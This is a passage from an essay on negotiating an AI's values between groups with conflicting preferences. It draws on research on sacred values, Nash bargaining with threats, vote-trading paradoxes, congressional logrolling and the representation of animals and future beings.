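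Leaders said similar things. In a 2006 interview, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad said that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

The deals were hypothetical, and the experiments measured how angrily people opposed them, not whether anyone would accept them. A symbolic concession may make people less angry without leading to an agreement. The researchers also couldn't assign sacred values at random, so people who held them may have differed from the others in other ways. In a summary for Library of Social Science (2018), Atran wrote that work with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, as well as Israelis and Palestinians, shows that material offers can backfire. This extends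 the finding to other disputes, but the work comes from the same circle of researchers. A more recent article, *What Sustains Wars*, reaches the same conclusion about the most committed fighters, who are a small part of any population.

If the finding carries over to A and B, the worst thing B could do is offer A a share of the profits from factory farming. A public statement by B that animal suffering matters might do more good and require B to give up less. The points table has no row for such a statement, so software that searched only for packages with more points would never suggest it.

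### Negotiating over values and over interests

Even in disputes milder than the one over Jerusalem, people negotiate differently when they believe their values are at stake. Fieke Harinck and colleagues reported early evidence of this in *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000). In their first study, people negotiating over interests were less motivated to cooperate than people negotiating over a question of evaluation, and more convinced that the other side wanted the opposite. In the second study, people negotiating over interests nevertheless found more trades and achieved higher joint outcomes, and a third study, in the field, gave the same result. Willingness to cooperate evidently isn't enough to make people trade over values.

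*Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004) suggests one reason. Negotiators who got stuck early over interests changed their approach and began to look for solutions that served both sides, but those who got stuck over values didn't. Firmness helps A and B only if a deadlock leads them to look for a better package, so firm delegates may be less useful in a dispute over animals than in one over salaries.

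Values can hinder negotiation even when they don't conflict. *Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two experiments, with 176 and 310 people, in which the two sides had different but compatible values. Participants acting on values were still more averse to trade-offs, offered more middle-ground compromises and liked the results less. Their joint outcomes were lower only in the second experiment.

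*Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts* (Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel, 2022) later replicated some of these findings but not others. In the experiment, 253 people each played the manager of a travel company that had to agree with another company on four hotel sites out of twelve. Half learned that their company cared about sustainable travel, and half that its customers liked nightlife. A computer program played the other company and ended by offering the best deal for both sides. The table shows results for participants who received no special advice, except for the figures on compromise sites, which include all participants.

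| Measure | Acting on values | Acting on customers' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise sites offered, out of 8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Value created for the other side per unit given up | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Satisfaction with the best deal, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

The two groups made equally bad trades, so the aversion to trade-offs didn't reappear there. They again differed in satisfaction, even though everyone in that comparison had reached the same deal. Advice to be collaborative, curious and creative nearly closed this gap, but didn't lead people acting on values to make better trades. Participants had only just read about their company's values, so people with lifelong convictions may react more strongly.

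*Are integrative or distributive outcomes more satisfactory?* (Stöckli and Tanner, 2014) reports three experiments in which people negotiating over interests preferred logrolling, where each side wins what matters most to it, but people negotiating over values tended to be more satisfied when both sides made concessions on everything. This is the most awkward result for using trade to set an AI's values, because A and B might like the even split, worth 50 points each, better than the package worth 75 and 70. If so, either the points leave out something the groups care about, such as not having traded away any of their values, or the groups would be making a mistake by their own standards, and an experimenter who assigns the points can't tell which.

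Some preparation helps people negotiate over values. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs negotiate over either resources or values. Pairs in value conflicts generally reached lower joint outcomes, but they did better than pairs in resource conflicts after thinking positively about the other party. Stressing a shared identity didn't help. In a follow-up, *Values and interests*, pairs reached the best joint outcomes when an implicit version of the positive-thinking exercise was combined with a mediator who gave firm direction.

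### How far refusals bend

Many people who call a value sacred give some of it up when they have to. Tenbrunsel and colleagues had 212 business students negotiate in pairs, as a logging company and a Native American tribe, over how many of four sacred groves the company could cut down. Before the talks, some students wrote passionately about the principles at stake and others wrote about their approach. The researchers also varied the fallback, a court case that each side thought it had either a 25 or a 75 percent chance of losing.

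When both sides expected to do well in court, 21 percent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 percent of the other pairs. When both expected to do badly, writing about principles made no significant difference. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred", because people refuse to compromise on them only when they have a good alternative to a deal. The percentages represent about five failed pairs in one group and one in the other, and the students were negotiating over fictional groves.

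The label is also a little unfair. A tribe that expects to lose all four groves in court may give up one to save three, and it does so for the sake of the groves. Ginges and colleagues note earlier findings that people can accept trading one sacred value for another, although they react with anger when asked to trade one for money. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 US residents about legal payments to kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would produce, but about 18 percent would switch to supporting it if the increase were large enough. They would accept a market in organs to save lives, which are also sacred to most people.

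People also refuse less firmly when harm is unlikely. Tenbrunsel and colleagues cite work by Baron and Leshner, who found that people were readier to accept a genetically engineered wheat with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm than one with a 1 in 10 chance. An AI's designers need this flexibility, because almost any policy has some tiny chance of violating almost any principle. An AI that gave one value infinite weight would devote all its resources to reducing that chance.

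### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers think people are right to refuse certain comparisons, because the values involved have no common scale. Suppose a member of A can't say whether a strong privacy rule is better or worse than full accommodation of her religion. If the two were equal, any small improvement to the privacy rule would make it the better option. But she may find the improved rule just as hard to compare. In that case the two were not equal, and any pair of numbers she enters in the points table misdescribes her values.

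The simplest trade still works despite this problem, since it requires only that A care more about animals than growth and B the reverse. Taking turns also works, because each group only has to name the question it wants next. The problem is more serious for the bargaining solutions, because they all rely on calculations with points.

Software that looks for acceptable trades can also leave people worse off when they can't rank some of the options. Suppose A has a strong privacy rule, and the software offers it religious accommodation instead. A doesn't consider this worse, so it agrees. The software then offers a slightly weaker privacy rule in return for the religious accommodation. A doesn't consider that worse either, so it agrees again and ends up with a weaker privacy rule than it started with. To prevent this, the software could check every new package against all the earlier ones,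 or make a change only when A positively judges it at least as good. The second rule is safer but blocks some trades that A might have welcomed.

People who believe in a common scale can reply that everyone makes such comparisons in practice. As Tenbrunsel and colleagues point out, nobody can spend an infinite amount on saving lives or protecting the environment. Any policy an AI follows will give up some of one value for some of another, at a rate someone could work out. But that doesn't show that the rate was right, or that A would have agreed to it.

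Trading may also lose what people have learned about when a value applies. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize averaging for this, and the same criticism applies to a deal that gives A the whole decision on animals. B's farmers and vets may know when a practice that looks cruel, such as shutting a sick animal away from the herd, prevents worse suffering. A points table records only that B cares little about animals. The deal could let A decide how much animal suffering matters and still require the AI to consult B's farmers about what causes it.

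### Rights as limits on trade

On a common view, a right is a claim that holds however much others would gain by ignoring it. Someone who believes that animals have rights will object to conceding on growth in exchange for their protection. Heretics who make concessions to people with hostile preferences have the same complaint. A trade improves on what would happen without it, but if that outcome already violates someone's rights, the victim has to give something up to get what was already theirs.

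It is also unclear who may give a right away. A person can agree to let an AI read her messages in return for something she wants more. But when A's representative makes that agreement, every member of A loses some privacy, including those who don't care about animals and get nothing they wanted in return.

Designers could deal with both problems by fixing certain rights as limits before trading starts, so that the parties bargain only over packages that respect them. This works best for limits on what the AI itself does. The AI can refrain from both torturing and deceiving people, whereas a duty to prevent all torture and deception could require it to watch everyone. Similarly, forbidding the AI to harm animals would leave B's farms alone, but forbidding anyone to harm them would settle the whole question in A's favour.

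The choice of limits also affects how the gains are divided. Suppose A wants strong privacy and the designers make it a right. Before either group has made an offer, A's score from an even split of the remaining questions rises from 50 to 60 and B's falls to 35. B would reasonably ask why privacy is protected and growth, which lifts people out of poverty, is not. The two groups may find it easier to agree on a few limits that neither wants to cross, such as a ban on torture, but those limits will leave most of their disagreements unresolved.

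### If A treats animals as untouchable

Suppose A announces that it will reject any package that doesn't give it the whole decision on animals. This removes the part of the frontier where A scores less than 60. With an even split as the fallback, the four bargaining solutions all lie on the part that remains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves slightly, to 72.4 for A and 73.4 for B, because the most B can get falls from 91.7 to 90. B loses almost nothing from A's refusal, since B put only 10 points on animals and was going to concede them anyway. B could likewise insist on the whole decision on growth without removing any of the four solutions.

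The refusal matters more when A is weak. If the fallback is the status quo, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains packages give A 55.7 and 36.4 points. Both totals are less than the whole decision on animals is worth to A, so the refusal rules out both packages. But if A walks away, B's policy on animals continues unchanged. A's position is like the tribe's when it expects to lose in court, and A might decide that getting most of what it wants for animals is better than getting none of it.

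If B makes the same claim about animals, with the opposite policy in mind, no package satisfies both groups. The only option left is an even split, which gives each group half of something it refuses to divide. One way out is to ask what each group wants to protect. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on historical cases, surveys and interviews with leaders to suggest that adversaries can sometimes overcome a deadlock by describing a sacred value differently. B's farmers might realize that they hold a way of life on the land sacred, and that small herds could preserve it after factory farms had closed. Redescribing the value won't help if they hold factory farming itself sacred.

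A group can also pretend that a question is untouchable. The table shows what A and B get under the Nash solution, with an even split as the fallback, if the software accepts every such claim.

| A's claims | B's claims | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 70 | 76.7 |
| animals | growth | 70 | 76.7 |
| religious observance | none | 75 | 70 |
| none | religious observance, privacy | 60 | 90 |
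| religious observance | religious observance, privacy | 50 | 50 |

The honest claims in the second row don't change the outcome. A does better by claiming that religious observance is untouchable, because it gets its way on animals either way. Limiting each group to one claim wouldn't stop this, since A would use its only claim on religious observance, which it cares about much less than animals. If both groups bluff about religious observance, they lose the whole deal.

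The software could discourage bluffing by attaching a penalty to each claim that a value is sacred, for instance by making the group give up points elsewhere. But this would treat sacred values as tradeable, and the people who sincerely hold them would be the most likely to leave the negotiation. As with stated points, past conduct is a better test. B can ask what A's members have given up for religious observance.

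## Threats, and deals that harm those outside them

A group can gain by lying about what it wants, as when it falsely calls a question untouchable. It can also gain by changing what happens if the talks fail. Suppose B announces that it will pay for new factory farms unless A accepts its terms. B doesn't want the farms, but it knows how much A would hate them.

This is a threat, a commitment to cause harm in order to extract concessions. B wants only the concessions, unlike people with hostile preferences, who want the harm itself. Building the farms would cost B money, so it would settle for almost anything. But it can demand as much as a fanatic could, because the most A will concede depends on how bad the farms are for A. An AI that read everyone's wishes accurately would know that B doesn't want the farms, but that wouldn't help if B had already signed an unbreakable contract with the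 builders.

### How a threat pays

Nash's 1950 solution takes the fallback as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases where the parties can make threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. The two commitments determine the fallback, and the sides then bargain from it.

Suppose the farms would take 30 points from A and 5 from B. A can threaten to tie up B's investments in pointless lawsuits, which would take 30 points from B and 5 from A. Without threats, the fallback is 50 points each. If only B makes a threat, the fallback is 20 for A and 45 for B. The table shows the Nash solution in each case.

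| | B makes no threat | B makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | A 70, B 76.7 | A 60, B 90 |
| A makes a threat | A 76.7, B 67.5 | A 65.6, B 82.5 |

Each group does better by making a threat, whatever the other does. All four packages are on the frontier, so successful threats waste nothing here. But if both groups make threats and the talks then fail, each gets 15 points instead of 50.

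The effect is easier to see if the groups can transfer points to each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that Nash's solution then coincides with the rival solutions other theorists had proposed. They split any such game into a cooperative part, where the players act as a team, and a competitive part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. With transfers, A and B would choose the package worth 150 in total and start from 75 each. B's threat puts B 25 points ahead in the fallback, and half of that lead moves from A to B, leaving A with 62.5 and B with 87.5. A threat is therefore worth half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the side making it.

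If A refused to give in, B would do better to forget the farms and keep its 50 points. A threat works only if the other side believes it, which is why Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, call commitment to threats a key feature of Nash's model. People find it hard to commit to carrying out their threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to allow iron-clad contracts, which would make threats as well as trades believable.

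Nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, but the other side may refuse or misunderstand, and a larger threat then does more harm. B's score rises from 76.7 to 90 if A gives in to B's threat and falls to 45 if A refuses, so the threat raises B's score on average as long as the chance of refusal is below about 30 percent. A careful negotiator would make the smallest threat that works, or commit only to a risk of harm. B has little reason to care that a failed threat would hurt A, and the animals on the new farms, far more than it hurts B.

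### When threats cancel the gains from trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a threat differs from a trade even when it succeeds. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

If people carry out even a few threats, the damage could exceed all the gains from trade. Suppose a deal raises the value of the future from 50 to 75 by A's standards, where 100 means all resources go to what A thinks best. If a unit of resources used for harm is ten times as bad as a unit used well is good, using 2.5 percent of all resources to carry out threats cancels the gain. If it is a hundred times as bad, 0.25 percent is enough.

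The loss depends on how a moral view weighs good and harm. The table shows whether MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future would achieve most of its potential value if a small but meaningful share of resources went into carrying out threats.

| Moral view | Harm weighs about as much as good | Harm weighs much more |
|---|---|---|
| Good has an upper limit, and harm is subtracted before the limit applies | likely | unlikely |
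| Good has an upper limit, and harm is subtracted afterwards | unlikely | unlikely |
| Good has no upper limit | uncertain | unlikely |

In the first row, a vast future may contain enough good to reach the limit many times over, so a little harm makes no difference. In the second row, good beyond the limit can't make up for harm. If harm has a limit at least as large as the limit on good, a vast future may reach both limits and have zero or negative value overall. If harm has no limit, the future will probably be worse than nothing. The third row is uncertain even when harm weighs no more than good, because people whose values have no upper limit often gain little from trade.

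People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing such threats is worth considerable effort and sacrifice, though they admit that they haven't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

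### Defences and what they cost

The designers could calculate the fallback as if nobody had made a threat. The software would keep the fallback at 50 each and recommend 70 for A and 76.7 for B, whatever B said about farms. B would still have good reason to accept, unless it had bound itself to refuse anything less than 90.

Threats are hard to recognise. B could say that it had always planned to build the farms, and the designers would have to guess what B would have done if it couldn't influence A. The designers could also define threats too broadly. If A declines to help with B's investments because it dislikes them, it isn't threatening B, and a rule that treated every refusal as a threat would take away A's right to say no.

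Alternatively, A could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If B believes A will stick to this, B has no reason to threaten, and A gets 70 instead of 60. If B builds the farms anyway, A gets 20. A therefore does better on average only if the policy deters B more than 80 percent of the time. The policy works badly against someone who made an unbreakable commitment before hearing of it, so both sides have reason to commit first. When the threat is to hurt animals, A's negotiators decide whether to refuse, but the animals suffer if B carries out the threat.

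Another proposal, which Tobias Baumann described in 2018, is to give an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would care about preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a certain meaningless object, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. Someone could then threaten the AI by threatening to make the object, and carrying out that threat would hurt no one. The AI would still lose resources whenever it gave in, and the proposal would work only if people making threats found the surrogate goal at least as convenient a target as the original one.

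The law could ban threats, and the specification could forbid the AI to help anyone make or carry out threats. Someone would still have to deal with threats made without the AI's help, which might mean monitoring private negotiations. The ban would also need an exception for punishing people who break it, since punishment is itself a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept such a legal system or that it would last. The example of A and B suggests one reason. B gets 82.5 when both sides make threats and 76.7 when neither does, so B would vote against the ban.

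### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Ordinary trades can also hurt people without either trader intending it. In 1973, the political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed that a series of vote trades can make everyone worse off, even though each trade benefits both traders. Their example, as Casella and Macé present it, has three voters and six proposals, which here are three groups, P, Q and R, and six rules for an AI. Each group has one vote on each rule. The table shows what each group gains or loses if a rule passes.

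| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| R | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every rule passes by two votes to one and each group scores 2. But Q strongly opposes rule 2 and only mildly supports rule 1, while R strongly opposes rule 1 and only mildly supports rule 2. Q agrees to vote against rule 1 in return for R voting against rule 2, and both rules fail. Q and R each avoid a loss of 4 and give up a gain of 2. The other pairs then make similar trades.

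| | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Q and R trade over rules 1 and 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q trade over rules 3 and 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| P and R trade over rules 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trade gives each trader 2 points and takes 6 from the third group. After three trades, every rule has failed and everyone is worse off than at the start. No group could have protected itself by refusing to trade, because the other two would have traded without it.

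Uslaner and Davis (1975) found in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that the paradox can also arise when proposals need unanimous support. A group that can veto a rule can trade its veto away, and the trade may hurt a group that had no say in it. Ruling out the paradox would require everyone's consent to the trades themselves.

Letting larger coalitions trade solves only part of the problem. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, prove that some finite series of trades always leads to a stable result, where nobody wants to trade further. If any coalition can trade, a stable result is on the frontier, but it may still be very unequal. Casella and Macé note that after Q and R make their first trade, they could also trade over rules 3 and 6. Q and R would then score 5 each and P would score −8, and no further trade would benefit everyone who would have to agree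 to it.

Whoever groups the questions into packages can cause similar harm. Casella and Macé describe work by Câmara and Eguia (2017) in which three voters each have a favourite proposal. A voter gains 3 if their own proposal passes and loses 2 for each other proposal that passes, so all three would fail in separate votes. But someone who controls the agenda can split each proposal in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Every bill gives two voters half a point and takes 2 points from the third, so all three pass by two votes to one. Each voter ends up with −1, whereas rejecting all three bills would have left them at 0. The people who write the list of questions for an AI's values would have this kind of power unless the parties could reject the whole result.

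### The case for logrolling

A small change to these numbers gives Buchanan and Tullock's case for vote trading. Suppose each voter gains 5 from their own proposal instead of 3. All three proposals still fail in separate votes, because the two voters who each lose a little outvote the one who gains a lot. If the voters agree to pass all three, each gains 5 from their own proposal and loses 4 from the other two, so everyone is better off by 1.

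People have reason to trade whether the trade raises or lowers the total. Two voters who support each other's proposals each gain if their own is worth more than 2 to them, while the third voter loses 4. The trade raises the total only if each trader's own proposal is worth more than 4. Between 2 and 4, both traders still gain, but their combined gain is smaller than the outsider's loss.

Buying votes raises the same problem. In another of Casella and Macé's examples, Ann and Alex would gain 12 and 10 from a proposal that would cost Bob 30. If Bob paid each of them 13 to vote against it, all three would be better off than if it passed. But like the farmers who traded votes over road repairs, Bob has to satisfy only a majority, so he needs just one of their votes. He can buy Alex's for 11 and leave Ann with nothing.

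Buchanan and Tullock's argument is therefore strongest when everyone affected takes part in the deal. Voting systems that let people move their own votes between questions, such as storable and quadratic votes, also give more influence to minorities who care strongly about a question, without letting two voters make a private bargain at a third voter's expense.

### Evidence from laboratories and legislatures

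In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) put 85 students into committees of five that voted on two or three issues. Everyone could see what each issue was worth to everyone else, and they had two or three minutes to swap votes on a computer. No trade that would benefit both traders was left at the end of 76 percent of rounds with two issues and 64 percent of rounds with three.

Only 17 to 26 percent of the trades immediately benefited both traders, and more than 40 percent changed nothing for either. The students often collected extra votes on issues they cared about, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. The most common result was the one that would have happened without trading. The researchers had chosen values that gave this result the highest total payoff, so the experiment shows how people trade but not whether trading usually helps.

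Who arranges the trades seems to matter. Casella and colleagues compared votes sold for money in an open market with sales arranged by the leaders of the majority and the minority. They predicted that in the market, the minority would win too often and trading could make the voters worse off overall. With leaders, the minority would win too rarely, but trading would still be better than not trading. Experiments strongly supported both predictions. This gives some support to having delegates bargain for large groups, although these leaders dealt with a single decision and could use money.

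Legislators rarely admit to trading votes, so researchers have to infer it from voting records. Stratmann (1995), in *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, examined votes on subsidies for farms, cities and labour and found that trading was widespread, that it changed the votes of many Democrats, and that the coalitions were quite stable. *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House* found an active coalition in 1985 and 1986 between representatives of tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and representatives of the poor. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* describes the best-known deal of this kind, in which members of Congress from farming districts supported food stamps in exchange for urban members' support for commodity programmes.

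Food stamps show how logrolling can help people with little power, though taxpayers outside the coalition also paid for the farm programmes. The tariff Congress passed in 1930 shows more of the harm. *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* found that senators whose states produced unrelated goods raised tariff rates by trading votes. Buyers of those goods paid more, and foreign producers had no vote in the Senate.

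Legislators may also trade for reasons of their own. In *Logrolling in Congress*, Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023) studied House of Representatives votes from 2005 to 2015, focusing on members who had attended the same school or university within four years of each other. Members followed these contacts most when a vote didn't matter to their own agenda or to their party, state delegation or committee colleagues. Trading votes didn't make members more effective at passing legislation, but it predicted promotion for both those who gave support and those who received it. People who trade on behalf of A and B could likewise benefit from a deal that does little for their groups.

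These studies show that trading occurs and often benefits the traders, but none of them measures the total effect on everyone, including how much other people lose.

### Those who cannot bargain

Poor Americans gained from the food stamp deal because their representatives had votes that members of Congress from farm districts needed, but animals have no such votes to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many groups have won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, but that the roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do any of this. People who don't yet exist can't either. Digital minds, if they can suffer, might not object even if they could speak, because their designers could make them enjoy servitude that is still bad for them.

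Beings outside a bargain can benefit from it only if one of the parties cares about them. Tomasik imagines a company that trains its robots with an algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the algorithm, and the legislature compromises by allowing it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer less, but only because some people campaigned for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about such cases because, if improving the lives of digital minds is cheap, a minority who care can pay the majority to do it.

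This kind of protection ends when the party loses interest. Suppose A's members swapped the points they give to animals with those they give to growth before the groups bargained. Under the Nash solution, A would then decide on growth and B on everything else, including animals, even though the animals' own interests had not changed.

Designers could give animals a representative in the bargaining or fix their protection before it starts. The table compares these two options under the Nash solution. The representative is again an equal third party that puts all its points on animals and supports A's policy on them. Under fixed protection, the AI follows A's policy on animals whatever the groups agree, and it splits the other three questions evenly if they reach no deal.

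| Arrangement | A puts 60 points on animals | A puts 5 points on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 70, B 76.7 | A 60, B 60, animals unprotected |
| Representative | A 75, B 70 | A 59.2, B 53.9 |
| Fixed protection | A 85.8, B 53.8 | A 62.5, B 51.7 |

While A cares about animals, neither a representative nor fixed protection gets them anything that A wouldn't have won for them. Both measures mainly shift points from B to A, and B loses far more under fixed protection because A no longer has to give up anything to get its animal policy. If A stops caring, both measures protect the animals fully, and B loses about the same under each. B might therefore accept a representative as insurance but reject fixed protection, seeing it as a way for A to get its policy without bargaining.

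A representative can also respond to new evidence, for example about which animals feel pain. But someone has to choose the representative, and A and B would each want one who shared their views. Future people pose a further difficulty, because the deal itself may influence who comes to exist and what they value.

Representatives are also vulnerable to threats. One who cares only about animals would give up almost anything else to stop B from building its farms. B has less to gain from threats when protection is fixed, because no negotiator has the authority to trade it away. B might still try to win concessions from A by threatening to build farms that the AI doesn't control.

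Fixed rules are more likely to be wrong, especially about minds nobody has built yet. Designers could set a few minimum protections against irreversible harm and let representatives bargain only for more. B would then know only the minimum it had to give up for animals.
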